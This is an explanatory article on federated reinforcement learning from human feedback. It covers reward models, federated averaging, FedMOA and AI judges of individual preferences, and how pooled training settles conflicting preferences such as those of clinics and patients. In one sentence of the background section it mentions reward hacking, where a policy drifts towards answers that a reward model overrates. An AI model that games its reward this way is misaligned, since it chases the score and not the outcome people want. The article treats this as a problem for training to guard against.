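# Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback: the problem of defining a reward for local user preferences

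## Reward models and federated training: the background

Federated reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers while the records of those judgements stay with the people or organisations that made them. It combines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with federated learning. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward learned from people's judgements. Federated learning trains one model on data held by many parties, without any of them sharing their data.

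Suppose a group of clinics wants a single assistant to draft replies to patients' messages. Doctors compare two drafts at a time and pick the better one. Those at one clinic mostly pick the short, firm draft, while those at another pick the draft that explains its reasons, even when it is three times as long. Each choice is attached to a patient's message, so no clinic will send its choices to the company that trains the assistant. The company therefore needs a reward that represents the judgements of doctors who disagree, without seeing those judgements. A chatbot developer faces much the same problem when phone users ask private questions and rate the answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, add that collecting such ratings centrally may break data-protection law where users have not explicitly consented. Researchers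 call each clinic or phone user a client, and the coordinating company the server.

### From preferences to a reward

The standard recipe for RLHF dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 and has three stages, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a base model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. They then train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, on records of which answers people preferred. In the last stage, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, and each answer it generates for scoring is called a rollout. By Lambert's count,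 InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. Leading developers now run many more rounds and mix in other kinds of training, but they still use a reward model to score answers wherever human preference is the target.

The raw material of the second stage is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a note of which one a person preferred. To turn pairs into scores, developers assume that the probability of a preference depends on the gap between two hidden scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

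$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit its parameters $\theta$ by minimising, over all the pairs, the loss

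$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model already puts the chosen answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. The loss contains no term for who made the choice. It treats every pair as the work of one slightly inconsistent judge, and that assumption comes under strain as soon as the clinics contradict each other.

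A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on differences between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. This is harmless with one central reward model. But if two clinics each train their own, one may score a reply at 4 and the other at 40 even when their doctors agree, so a server that averages the two scores is averaging numbers that have no common zero point.

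A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and it has seen a limited range of text. A policy that maximises its score without restraint tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

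Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probability distributions differ. Increasing $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ but leaves less room to increase the reward.

The penalty is asymmetric, and it is large where the new policy gives high probability to text that the old model gave low probability. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to an answer that the old model gave 0.001, that answer contributes $0.5 \times \log 500$, or about 3.1, to the divergence. If the two probabilities are swapped, it contributes almost nothing. For the clinics, this means that a preference for the assistant's default style incurs little penalty, while a preference for a style the old model hardly ever produced needs enough reward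 to outweigh the penalty.

Three algorithms recur in the federated systems.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It removes the incentive to go further once an answer's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value. The "expected" score comes from a value model, a further large network that the developer has to train alongside the policy.
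- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model, and so saves memory. The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Within a prompt, then, the zero point and the scale of the rewards cancel out.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in May 2023, aims at the same penalised objective but, as Lambert explains, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ in place of the score, so the policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward.

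In ordinary RLHF, one organisation holds the preference pairs. Unlike the clinics' company, it can run any of these methods on its own machines, read the pairs, throw out bad ones and ask the raters what they meant.

### One round of federated averaging

The usual way to train on data that stays put is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a number of updates, called local steps, and sends the resulting parameters back. The server then averages them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the survey *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, give the version that weights clients by the amount of data they hold:

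$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, \theta^{k,t+1}.$$

Here $\theta^{k,t+1}$ is what client $k$ sends back in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $N$ is the total across all $K$ clients. The server repeats the round until the model stops improving.

In most learning tasks the weight $n_k/N$ is a statistical convenience, but with preference data it also determines how much each client's preferences count. A clinic with 900 recorded choices gets nine times the weight of a clinic with 100, whether or not it has nine times the patients.

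Local steps reduce communication, since a client that makes fifty updates before reporting back needs far fewer rounds than one that reports after each. But when clients' data differ, local steps can move the averaged model away from the optimum of the combined loss. For example, two clinics of equal weight might train a model with a single parameter $\theta$. Clinic A's loss is $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1. Clinic B's loss is $\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at +1 and rises nine times as steeply at the same distance from its minimum. The combined loss is lowest at 0.8. If each clinic takes one small step per round, the server's average follows the slope of the combined loss and settles at 0.8. If each clinic trains to its own optimum before reporting, the server averages −1 and +1 and gets 0, because the end points don't reflect how steep each loss was.

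Real training falls somewhere between those extremes. Wu and colleagues describe the same effect for reward models. Each client's model moves towards the optimum for its own data, the average of these models lands away from the optimum for all clients together, and training takes longer to reach a given quality. They attribute this to differences in the clients' prompts and in their preferences. Two clinics may hold different prompts, because one treats children and the other treats the elderly, while their doctors would agree about any given pair of replies. One reward function could then fit both clinics, and fewer local steps per round would help to find it. If the doctors disagree about the same pair, which is preference heterogeneity, no number of extra rounds will produce a single score that satisfies both.

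Model size is the other practical obstacle. Guo and colleagues call it impractical to retrain a full large language model in a federated system, because sending the parameters and training them on each client's hardware would take too much bandwidth and computation. The common remedy is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves the large model fixed. For a chosen weight matrix $W$, the client trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the client trains and sends about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

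Adapters also complicate averaging, because the server needs the average of the products $BA$, and averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately gives a different result. For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one client sends $B = A = 1$ while another sends $B = A = -1$. Both clients have made the same change to the model, since each product is 1, but the averaged factors are both zero, so the change is lost. Guo and colleagues list one fix, FLoRA, which stacks the clients' adapters instead of averaging them.

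### What a client can send in place of its data

Clients in federated training don't have to send a full set of parameters. *Federated reasoning LLMs*, a survey by Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes a more general round in which each client computes some "local knowledge" from its private data, and the server combines what the clients send and returns the result. In federated RLHF, clients can send the parameters of a reward model or other judge, an update to the policy, or scores for answers that the server generated. Who holds the reward, and therefore who can check it, depends on which of these the clients send.

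In the approach of Wu and colleagues, each client trains a judge on its own preference pairs and uploads the parameters. The server averages the judges into one, generates pairs of answers to its own prompts, has the averaged judge choose between them, and trains the policy with DPO on the resulting artificial preferences. The clients never have to train the policy, and the server can test the averaged judge on any text. But the policy learns the clients' preferences only through that judge, so if averaging has blurred the difference between two opposed tastes, the policy will blur it too.

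When clients send policy updates, each client either computes the reward itself or trains without a separate reward model. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method of the second kind, FedDPO, in which each client trains its own copy of the language model with the DPO loss. A client can also run PPO or GRPO against a private reward. *FedMOA* (2026) uses GRPO for clients whose rewards differ. The server receives the change in a client's policy but not the reward behind it, which makes a mistaken reward hard to spot. This arrangement also places the greatest demands on the client's hardware. PPO needs the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model. GRPO removes only the value model, and it needs several generated answers to every prompt.

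Scores are the smallest messages a client can send. The server generates answers, sends them out, and gets back one number per answer from each client or group of clients. It then has to merge these numbers into a single reward. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) examines how to do this. Scores from different clients share no zero point unless someone imposes one. Collecting enough scores is also difficult. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts, so a comparable run would need at least that many scores from every clinic. That is too many for doctors to assign by hand, so in practice each client needs an automatic scorer, which has to be learned from the client's own preference pairs.

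Keeping preference pairs local is not enough to make them private, because the shared parameters, updates and scores can all reveal something about the underlying data.

### Where federated training is in use

Federated learning runs at scale in at least one consumer product, Google's phone keyboard Gboard. Xu and Zhang (2025), two Google employees, state in the post *Synthetic and federated* that all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data use federated learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one user's data can affect the trained model. A phone joins a training round only when it meets certain local conditions. It clips its update to cap a single user's influence, and the server adds noise before applying the combined result. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* dates the first such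 privacy mechanism, in a Spanish model, to 2020.

Small keyboard models predict the next word, complete phrases and decode swipes across the keys. Training them doesn't require a reward model, because the word the user goes on to type is the right answer. A preference pair takes more work from the user, who has to read two answers and choose one.

Xu and Zhang say that training large language models on phones strains current federated systems. For its larger models, which handle tasks such as proofreading, Google instead trains small models on the phones and uses them to estimate which machine-written examples most resemble real typing. It then gives those examples more weight when fine-tuning the proofreading model on its own servers. Users' data therefore influence a deployed large model, but only through how people type, and nobody has been asked which of two corrections they prefer.

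A search of Google's publications on Gboard and of recent research papers found no report of federated preference training on a deployed language model with real users. The search did not cover Apple or Meta, or hospitals and banks, which could be running such training without publishing it. The research is at an early stage. Wei and colleagues describe federated reinforcement learning for reasoning models as a direction for future work, and Wu and colleagues built their own benchmark because none existed. As late as April 2026, Wang, Zhang and Ying, in *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization*, tested a method meant for phones and similar devices on four control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator.

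## When a reward can be computed and when it cannot

A program can compute the reward for a simulated robot in MuJoCo, for instance from how far forward the robot has moved, but there is no such measure for a reply to a patient. Lambert and Calandra argue more generally in *The Alignment Ceiling* that open-ended writing is less closely tied to a notion of reward than control tasks are.

Some language tasks resemble the robot's. Wei and colleagues note that a program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run generated code against test cases. A few lines of code can also check whether an answer follows a required format, such as being a valid table or ending with a number. Scores like these are algorithmic rewards, which a fixed procedure computes without asking or imitating a person. According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*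 (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, such feedback usually contains little noise but exists only where something outside the model can confirm that an answer is correct.

Tone, caution and the choice of which facts to stress have no outside check of that kind. Length is slightly different, because a program can count the words in a reply, but it can't work out from the count how many this reader wanted.

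### One prompt and two users

Suppose two patients send the clinics' assistant the same question: "I take one tablet twice a day and have 36 left. How long will they last?" The assistant drafts two replies. The first says only "18 days." The second adds the division and suggests ordering a repeat prescription a week before the tablets run out. One patient prefers the first, and the other prefers the second. A checker that looks for the number 18 gives both replies a reward of 1, and gives 0 to a reply that says 72 days.

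GRPO scores each reply against the other replies to the same prompt. Suppose correct replies get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, and the policy generates eight replies, of which four are short and correct, two are long and correct, and two are wrong. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every correct reply gets an advantage of +0.58 and every wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes the wrong replies rarer, but short and long correct replies get the same advantage. Once all eight replies are correct, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no further training signal for that prompt.

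To steer the assistant towards one style, someone has to add a term to the reward, such as a small deduction per word for the first patient or a bonus for an explained step for the second. If every client could write down such terms, no one would need to learn a reward from preference pairs.

### FedMOA: clients that write their own rewards

*FedMOA*, which researchers at the University of Maryland and Cisco posted in February 2026, starts from clients that can do this. Each client $m$ has a list of reward terms $r_k$ with weights $w_k$ that are never negative and sum to 1, and it trains on the weighted sum

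$$r_w = \sum_k w_k\, r_k.$$

The first term, $r_0$, always measures accuracy on the client's task. For the maths clients, the other terms are a format reward and a "tag count" reward for using the required tags. The programming clients can also have terms for code format, length or repetition. The paper names these terms without giving their formulas.

A fixed set of weights causes trouble because some terms are much easier to satisfy than others. In the paper's trial runs, the format and tag rewards rose almost to their maximum early on, while the accuracy reward stayed much lower and kept fluctuating. FedMOA therefore changes the weights during local training. At each step $t$ the client computes, for each term, the gradient $g_k^{(t)}$ of that term's loss with respect to one hidden layer of the model. It compares this gradient with the one from the step before and adjusts the weight:

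$$\Delta_k^{(t)} = g_k^{(t)\top} g_k^{(t-1)}, \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k + \lambda\, \Delta_k^{(t)}.$$

A term's weight goes up when its successive gradients point the same way, which means the model is still making steady progress on that term, and goes down when they point in opposite directions. The client then adjusts the weights so that they again sum to 1. Suppose three terms start with a weight of one third each, and the inner products are +4 for accuracy and −2 for each of the others. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the value in the experiments, the weight on accuracy rises to 0.373 and the other two weights fall to 0.313.

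These weights describe the state of training, not how much a user cares about each term. Even if a user valued the tags as highly as correct answers, the weight on tags would shrink once the model had learned to produce them.

At the end of a round, each client sends the server its model parameters together with the names and current weights of its reward terms. The server sorts the clients into task groups by the names of their terms, and within each group it gives client $m$ the share

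$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s_m = \frac{1}{w_0^{(m)} + \varepsilon},$$

where $w_0^{(m)}$ is the client's accuracy weight and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A low accuracy weight earns a large share, on the theory that accuracy has lost weight because the client has nearly mastered it. The rule can be steep. Two clients with accuracy weights of 0.4 and 0.5 get 62% and 38% of the average, but with weights of 0.2 and 0.5 they get 95% and 5%. The server averages the models within each group by these shares, then averages the groups by the amount of data they hold, and sends the result back to everyone.

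The shares rely on disagreement between successive gradients as a sign that a term has converged. But gradients also disagree when training on that term is noisy, and the accuracy reward is the noisy one. A client could lose accuracy weight, and so gain influence over the shared model, without having learned much.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and short Python programs (MBPP for training, HumanEval for testing). Most maths runs had ten simulated clients and three rounds of communication. The runs with mixed data had fifteen clients, five for each dataset. The baseline, FedGRPO, runs ordinary GRPO on each client and averages the results with FedAvg. The table gives the shared model's accuracy in per cent, with the baseline first and FedMOA second.

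| Clients' data and rewards | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same rewards | 73.3 → 73.7 | 64.5 → 66.9 | 54.9 → 54.9 |
| Same data, different rewards | 72.9 → 74.9 | 65.8 → 67.0 | 53.7 → 55.5 |
| Different data, different rewards | 72.3 → 72.4 | 62.6 → 64.8 | 50.6 → 52.4 |

FedMOA matches or beats the baseline on every result in the table, but the margins are small and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each 1.8-point gain there means three more problems solved. The largest gain, 2.4 points on MATH, came when all the clients had the same rewards, so it can't be due to reconciling different ones. The average accuracy of the clients' own models fell slightly on both maths sets when the clients had the same data and different rewards. With mixed data it rose, most clearly on HumanEval, from 45.7% to 49.0%.

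An ablation on MATH with mixed data added the two parts of the method one at a time. The server's weighting alone raised accuracy from 62.6% to 64.0%. Adding the adaptive reward weights raised it to 64.8% and increased the average combined reward from 0.776 to 0.827. The server's weighting alone produced 1.4 of the 2.2 points gained, which is puzzling. Without adaptation, the accuracy weights should stay at their starting values, so the server can't use them to identify which clients have made progress.

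FedMOA addresses part of the federated problem by letting clients with different lists of reward terms train one model together without first agreeing on a common formula. But the clients' rewards differ without conflicting. On the maths tasks, one group of clients rewards accuracy, format and tags, a second rewards accuracy and format, and a third rewards accuracy and tags, so an answer that gets full marks from the first group also gets full marks from the other two. In the tablet question, one patient wants the explanation left out and the other wants it included, so no answer could get full marks from both.

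The method also assumes that every client in a task group measures accuracy in the same way, so the server can compare their results. A clinic that cares about how gently a reply breaks bad news has no such measure. It would first have to turn its doctors' judgement into a score that a program can compute.

### Reference answers and rubrics

Before developers used language models to grade free text, they often scored it by its overlap with a reference answer. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human translation. This works best when good answers look alike. Wei and colleagues describe a federated system for translating between C# and Java that scored more than 40% higher than models trained by single clients on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for program code. They used overlap for evaluation. Even with code, researchers training models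 soon preferred running the output to measuring its overlap. Lambert and Calandra list early reward designs that use unit tests or combine scores for execution, syntax and meaning.

Word overlap with a reference reply is a poor reward for replies to patients, for two reasons. First, a reply can score highly while meaning the opposite of the reference. "Do not take the tablets with food" contains every word of "Take the tablets with food", in the same order. Second, if the reference is the short reply to the tablet question, the long reply scores lower because of its extra words, so whoever picks the reference has already decided which patient gets the answer they prefer.

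A written rubric needs no reference. It lists attributes such as accuracy, clarity and warmth, with instructions for scoring each one, and a person or a language model assigns the scores. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* explains that developers write detailed scoring guidelines to reduce variation between annotators. This is sensible when the variation comes from carelessness, but in the clinics' case it is partly what the reward is supposed to represent. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) likewise objects that standardised rubrics hide differences in how people judge and apply criteria.

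Each clinic could instead write its own rubric and choose its own weights. The result would resemble a FedMOA reward, with a language model scoring the terms that no program can. This relies on doctors being able to say what they want, which people do not reliably do well. He et al. cite an earlier study in which people repeatedly revised their written instructions to a labelling model. When they had no correct labels to check against, their revisions did not reliably improve the model's accuracy.

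### How well AI judges predict one person's choice

A language model can also judge answers without a detailed rubric. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two ways to do this. The developer can ask the model which of two answers a person would prefer and train a reward model on its choices, or ask it for a reward directly. The developer puts the criteria in the prompt. Anthropic's "constitutional AI", for example, uses a written list of principles that describe good and bad responses.

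*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) contrasts human feedback, which is noisy but fairly unbiased, with AI feedback, which is consistent but biased. Consistency also has a drawback when users disagree. A judge given only the tablet question and the two replies will return the same verdict for both patients, so it will be wrong about one of them every time.

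Most tests of AI judges compare them with a majority or an average, so they don't show how well the judges do for individuals. He and colleagues tested this by recruiting 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of replies from a public dataset, choosing the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless in the other. Annotators could also choose neither. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator made 100 judgements per task, for 4,200 in all. Four language models then predicted each person's answers on 60 pairs held back for testing.

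Without any information about the person, the models were right 45.2% of the time on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Accuracy varied widely between annotators. On the harmlessness task, the four models scored between 5% and 18% for one annotator and between 53% and 67% for another.

Much of the error comes from comparisons where the annotators had no preference. They chose neither reply in 43.9% of the harmlessness comparisons and 31.1% of the helpfulness ones, whereas the models almost always picked one. It follows by arithmetic that when annotators did have a preference, the models matched it roughly 80% of the time on harmlessness and 70% on helpfulness. A reward based on such a judge would reflect clear preferences fairly well, but it would also push the policy toward one reply when the person had no preference.

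He and colleagues then personalised the judges by adding one to eight of the annotator's own past judgements to the prompt. Some versions also included a log of the annotator's clicks and reading times, and others included the reasons the annotator gave aloud while watching a replay of the task. Averaged over all 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, accuracy rose only to 48.0% on harmlessness and 51.0% on helpfulness. The setting they recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without the examples and reasons. The click logs often made predictions worse. After correction for the number of combinations tested, only three gains remained statistically significant, all on harmlessness.

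The personal examples carry some information about the person, since accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness when the researchers swapped in another annotator's examples. To put these gains in perspective, the next table compares simple predictors on the pairs where at least two of the three annotators agreed, with accuracy always measured against the individual's own choice.

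| Prediction for each person | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The majority choice of the pair's three annotators | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Personalised AI judge, average of all settings | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| The answer this person gives most often | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| The answer all annotators together give most often | 45.1% | 34.3% |

The score in the first row is inflated because the person's own choice is one of the three that make up the majority, so a predictor of this kind can hardly score below 67%. The predictor also needs human labels for the pair being judged, which nobody has for answers that a policy has just generated. The third row is a more informative comparison. On harmlessness, the average personalised judge did no better than a rule that ignores both replies and always gives the person's most common answer. On helpfulness, the judge did better than the rule, but the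 difference over all the test pairs was not statistically significant.

AI judges have the most difficulty when a person disagrees with the majority, which happened in 20.2% of the harmlessness judgements and 23.3% of the helpfulness ones. The personalised judges gave the person's exact answer in 36.7% and 36.0% of these cases, respectively. Any predictor based on the majority would by definition score zero here, as He and colleagues point out, but a random guess among three answers would score 33.3%. The personalised judges therefore beat chance by about three points, averaged over all settings.

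All four judge models in this experiment are now well behind the best available. *LLMAdBench* (2026) used newer models to predict people's choices between chatbot answers that contained advertising. A majority vote of eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, matched held-out human choices 47.9% of the time when the advertising was labelled and 50.4% when it was not, again with three possible answers. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored higher after training on human preferences, at 50.5% and 55.8%. Five of the eight large models also agreed with one another more than with the other three, so their votes were not independent. Because the task is different and the scores pool everyone's choices, they can't show whether newer judges predict individuals better. They do show that neither a newer model nor a panel of them removes the need for data from people.

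Validating an AI judge against average human ratings can make it look more useful for individuals than it is. *Puda* (2026), a system for personalised AI that leaves users in control of their data, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate how well recommendations suit a user. It compared the model with eight human raters on three measures. The reliability of the eight raters' average was between 0.80 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but that of a single rater was only 0.33 to 0.47. The model's correlation with the average was between 0.45 and 0.53. If the raters differed only by random noise, its correlation with a single rater would be about 0.3 to 0.4.

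Language-model judges do somewhat better at catching plain mismatches. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model used written profiles of 47 listeners, generated from their listening histories, to assess episodes suggested by two recommender models. It caught 66% of the episodes that clashed strongly with a listener's taste. Giving it the full history instead of the profile made little difference. However, choosing between two acceptable replies requires finer distinctions than spotting a bad podcast recommendation.

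For federated training, the most useful of these results may be that spoken reasons help. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed a public preference dataset and found that plain choices held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' aggregate preference, while scores and written comments added little. A study by He and colleagues found that an individual's reasons were the most helpful addition. A client that wants a judge for its own users may therefore have to collect more than preference pairs. Collecting reasons takes roughly five times the annotation time of click logs. Reasons are also private, and a clinic that put its doctors' reasons and patients' messages into a prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be sending them to an outside company.

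### Federated training on AI-generated labels

If people's judgements are scarce and costly, a client could have a language model produce the preference pairs. Guo and colleagues propose this as a direction for federated training, which they call federated RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They cite experiments in centralised training in which AI labels gave results comparable to those from human labels. Wei and colleagues mention one early, simple federated design of this kind, and consider its effects on model quality, communication and privacy largely unexplored.

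Guo and colleagues question whether the labelling model in their own proposal can produce good enough preferences to reward its fine-tuned version. The labelling model is the original pre-trained model, which is general-purpose and has not been fine-tuned for the clients' tasks. If its preferences aren't good enough, each client needs access to an additional language model, which further complicates an already demanding system.

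Evidence from centralised training gives the doubt some support. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* reports work suggesting that many of the gains from AI feedback come from using a labelling model much stronger than the model in training. A client that labels with its own base model would not have that advantage. The review also reports that AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, so other researchers mixed AI labels with human ones.

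Using a labelling model can also erase differences in preference between clinics, and a stronger model would not fix this. If two clinics give the same model the same instructions and the same pair of replies, they will normally get the same label, even if their doctors disagree. That disagreement would be missing from the labels before federated training began, so training would combine only the clinics' different prompts. To restore it, each clinic would have to collect choices from its own doctors and show the model a sample of them.

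## What a single learned reward does with conflicting preferences

The choices that clinics collect from their doctors conflict, but the server still has to produce one reward model. That model gives an answer the same score regardless of who reads it, so fitting it means resolving every conflict in somebody's favour. Standard training does this by a voting rule that developers rarely choose deliberately. In a federated system, the number of local training steps can change whose preferences prevail.

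### What a client's choices reveal

A client's choices reveal the differences between its scores, but not their zero point. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the size of a difference. If a client picks answer A over answer B with probability $p$, then

$$r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a client picks A 88% of the time, its reward for A is 2 higher than its reward for B. If another client picks B 99.3% of the time, its reward for B is 5 higher. The second client's larger gap may only reflect more consistent choices rather than stronger feelings.

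The model in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) distinguishes how strongly a user prefers an answer from how consistently they choose it. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every answer, and picks A over B with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(A)-u(B))\big)$, where $\kappa$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. A reward difference of 5 in favour of B can come from $\kappa = 5$ and a utility gap of 1, or from $\kappa = 50$ and a gap of 0.1. The client's preference for B is much weaker in the second case, but it chooses B equally often in both. Because only the product of $\kappa$ and the utility gap affects choices, collecting more preference pairs can't separate them. Gölz and colleagues assume the same $\kappa$ for everybody, and under that assumption a bigger difference does mean a stronger preference. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based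 Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) notes that this no longer holds in the limit of perfectly consistent choices, because the choices then show only the order of the answers.

Clinics could differ in how consistently they label. One might have a rule that replies must always give reasons, so its doctors pick the longer draft nearly every time, even if they care only mildly. Another might leave the labelling to whoever is free at the end of a shift, which makes its choices less consistent. The first clinic's fitted scores will be much further apart, and a server that compares the two sets of scores will overestimate how strongly that clinic's doctors prefer the longer drafts.

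### Sixty clients against forty

In the earlier question about the tablets, A is the short reply and B is the one that explains the division. Suppose a hundred clients have each judged this pair so often that how frequently they choose each reply matches their probability of choosing it. Sixty of them score A above B by 2, and the other forty score B above A by 5.

If the server could pool all the choices, with equal weight for each client, it would find that A wins with probability

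$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.007 = 0.531.$$

A single reward model reproduces this figure by scoring A above B by $\log(0.531/0.469)$, or about 0.12. Averaging the clients' scores instead puts B ahead by 0.8, since $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 5 = -0.8$.

The two methods disagree because the logistic function flattens out. Pooling counts only choices, so once a client picks B almost every time, a stronger preference for B has little effect. The sixty clients alone contribute 0.528 to the pooled probability of choosing A, which is more than half, so the pooled reward favours A however far ahead the other forty score B. The average score favours B once the forty clients' lead exceeds 3.

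The pooled reward and the averaged scores also lead to different policies. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the old model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the old model was equally likely to give either reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, the pooled reward produces a policy that gives the short reply about 78% of the time, while the averaged scores produce one that almost never gives it.

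Now let the server fit the same score difference by FedAvg. The model has one parameter, $d = r(A) - r(B)$. For a client that picks A with probability $p_k$, the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss is $\sigma(d) - p_k$, so one local step with learning rate $\eta$ takes its copy to $d - \eta(\sigma(d) - p_k)$. When the server averages a hundred such copies, it gets

$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\,\big(\sigma(d) - 0.531\big).$$

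This converges at $d = 0.12$, where $\sigma(d) = 0.531$, so the server scores A above B. If each client instead trains until it minimizes its own loss, sixty clients return $d = 2$ and forty return $d = -5$, regardless of where they started. The average is $-0.8$, so the server scores B above A.

Between these extremes, the result shifts gradually from one answer to the other. At a learning rate of 1, $d$ settles just above zero with seventeen local steps per round and just below zero with eighteen. An engineer who goes from seventeen to eighteen to save bandwidth therefore changes which patients get the reply they prefer. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, too many local steps pulled the model away from a known optimum. Here neither result is clearly the error, because one comes from counting choices and the other from adding up preference strengths, and someone has to decide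 which the reward should do.

Taking strength into account does not by itself make B the fairer answer either. Suppose the sixty clients have $\kappa = 2$ and a utility gap of 1, while the forty have $\kappa = 50$ and a gap of 0.1. The choices are the same as before, but A now has the higher average utility, by $0.6 - 0.04 = 0.56$.

Small datasets can also prevent local training from converging. A client that prefers B by a true difference of 5 has a 71% chance of never picking A in fifty recorded choices. If it never does, its loss keeps falling as $d$ goes towards minus infinity, so the number it sends back depends on when training stopped.

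### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Real prompts have more than two possible answers, and for that case Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule that pooled training follows. It ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. In this setting it is the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives:

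$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b).$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the general problem as hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The obvious example is who is choosing. They imagine an assistant that helps school students apply to college, whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most raters would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Leaving it out makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who can't otherwise see how to pay.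 The pooled reward favours leaving it out, for the same reason that it favoured A above.

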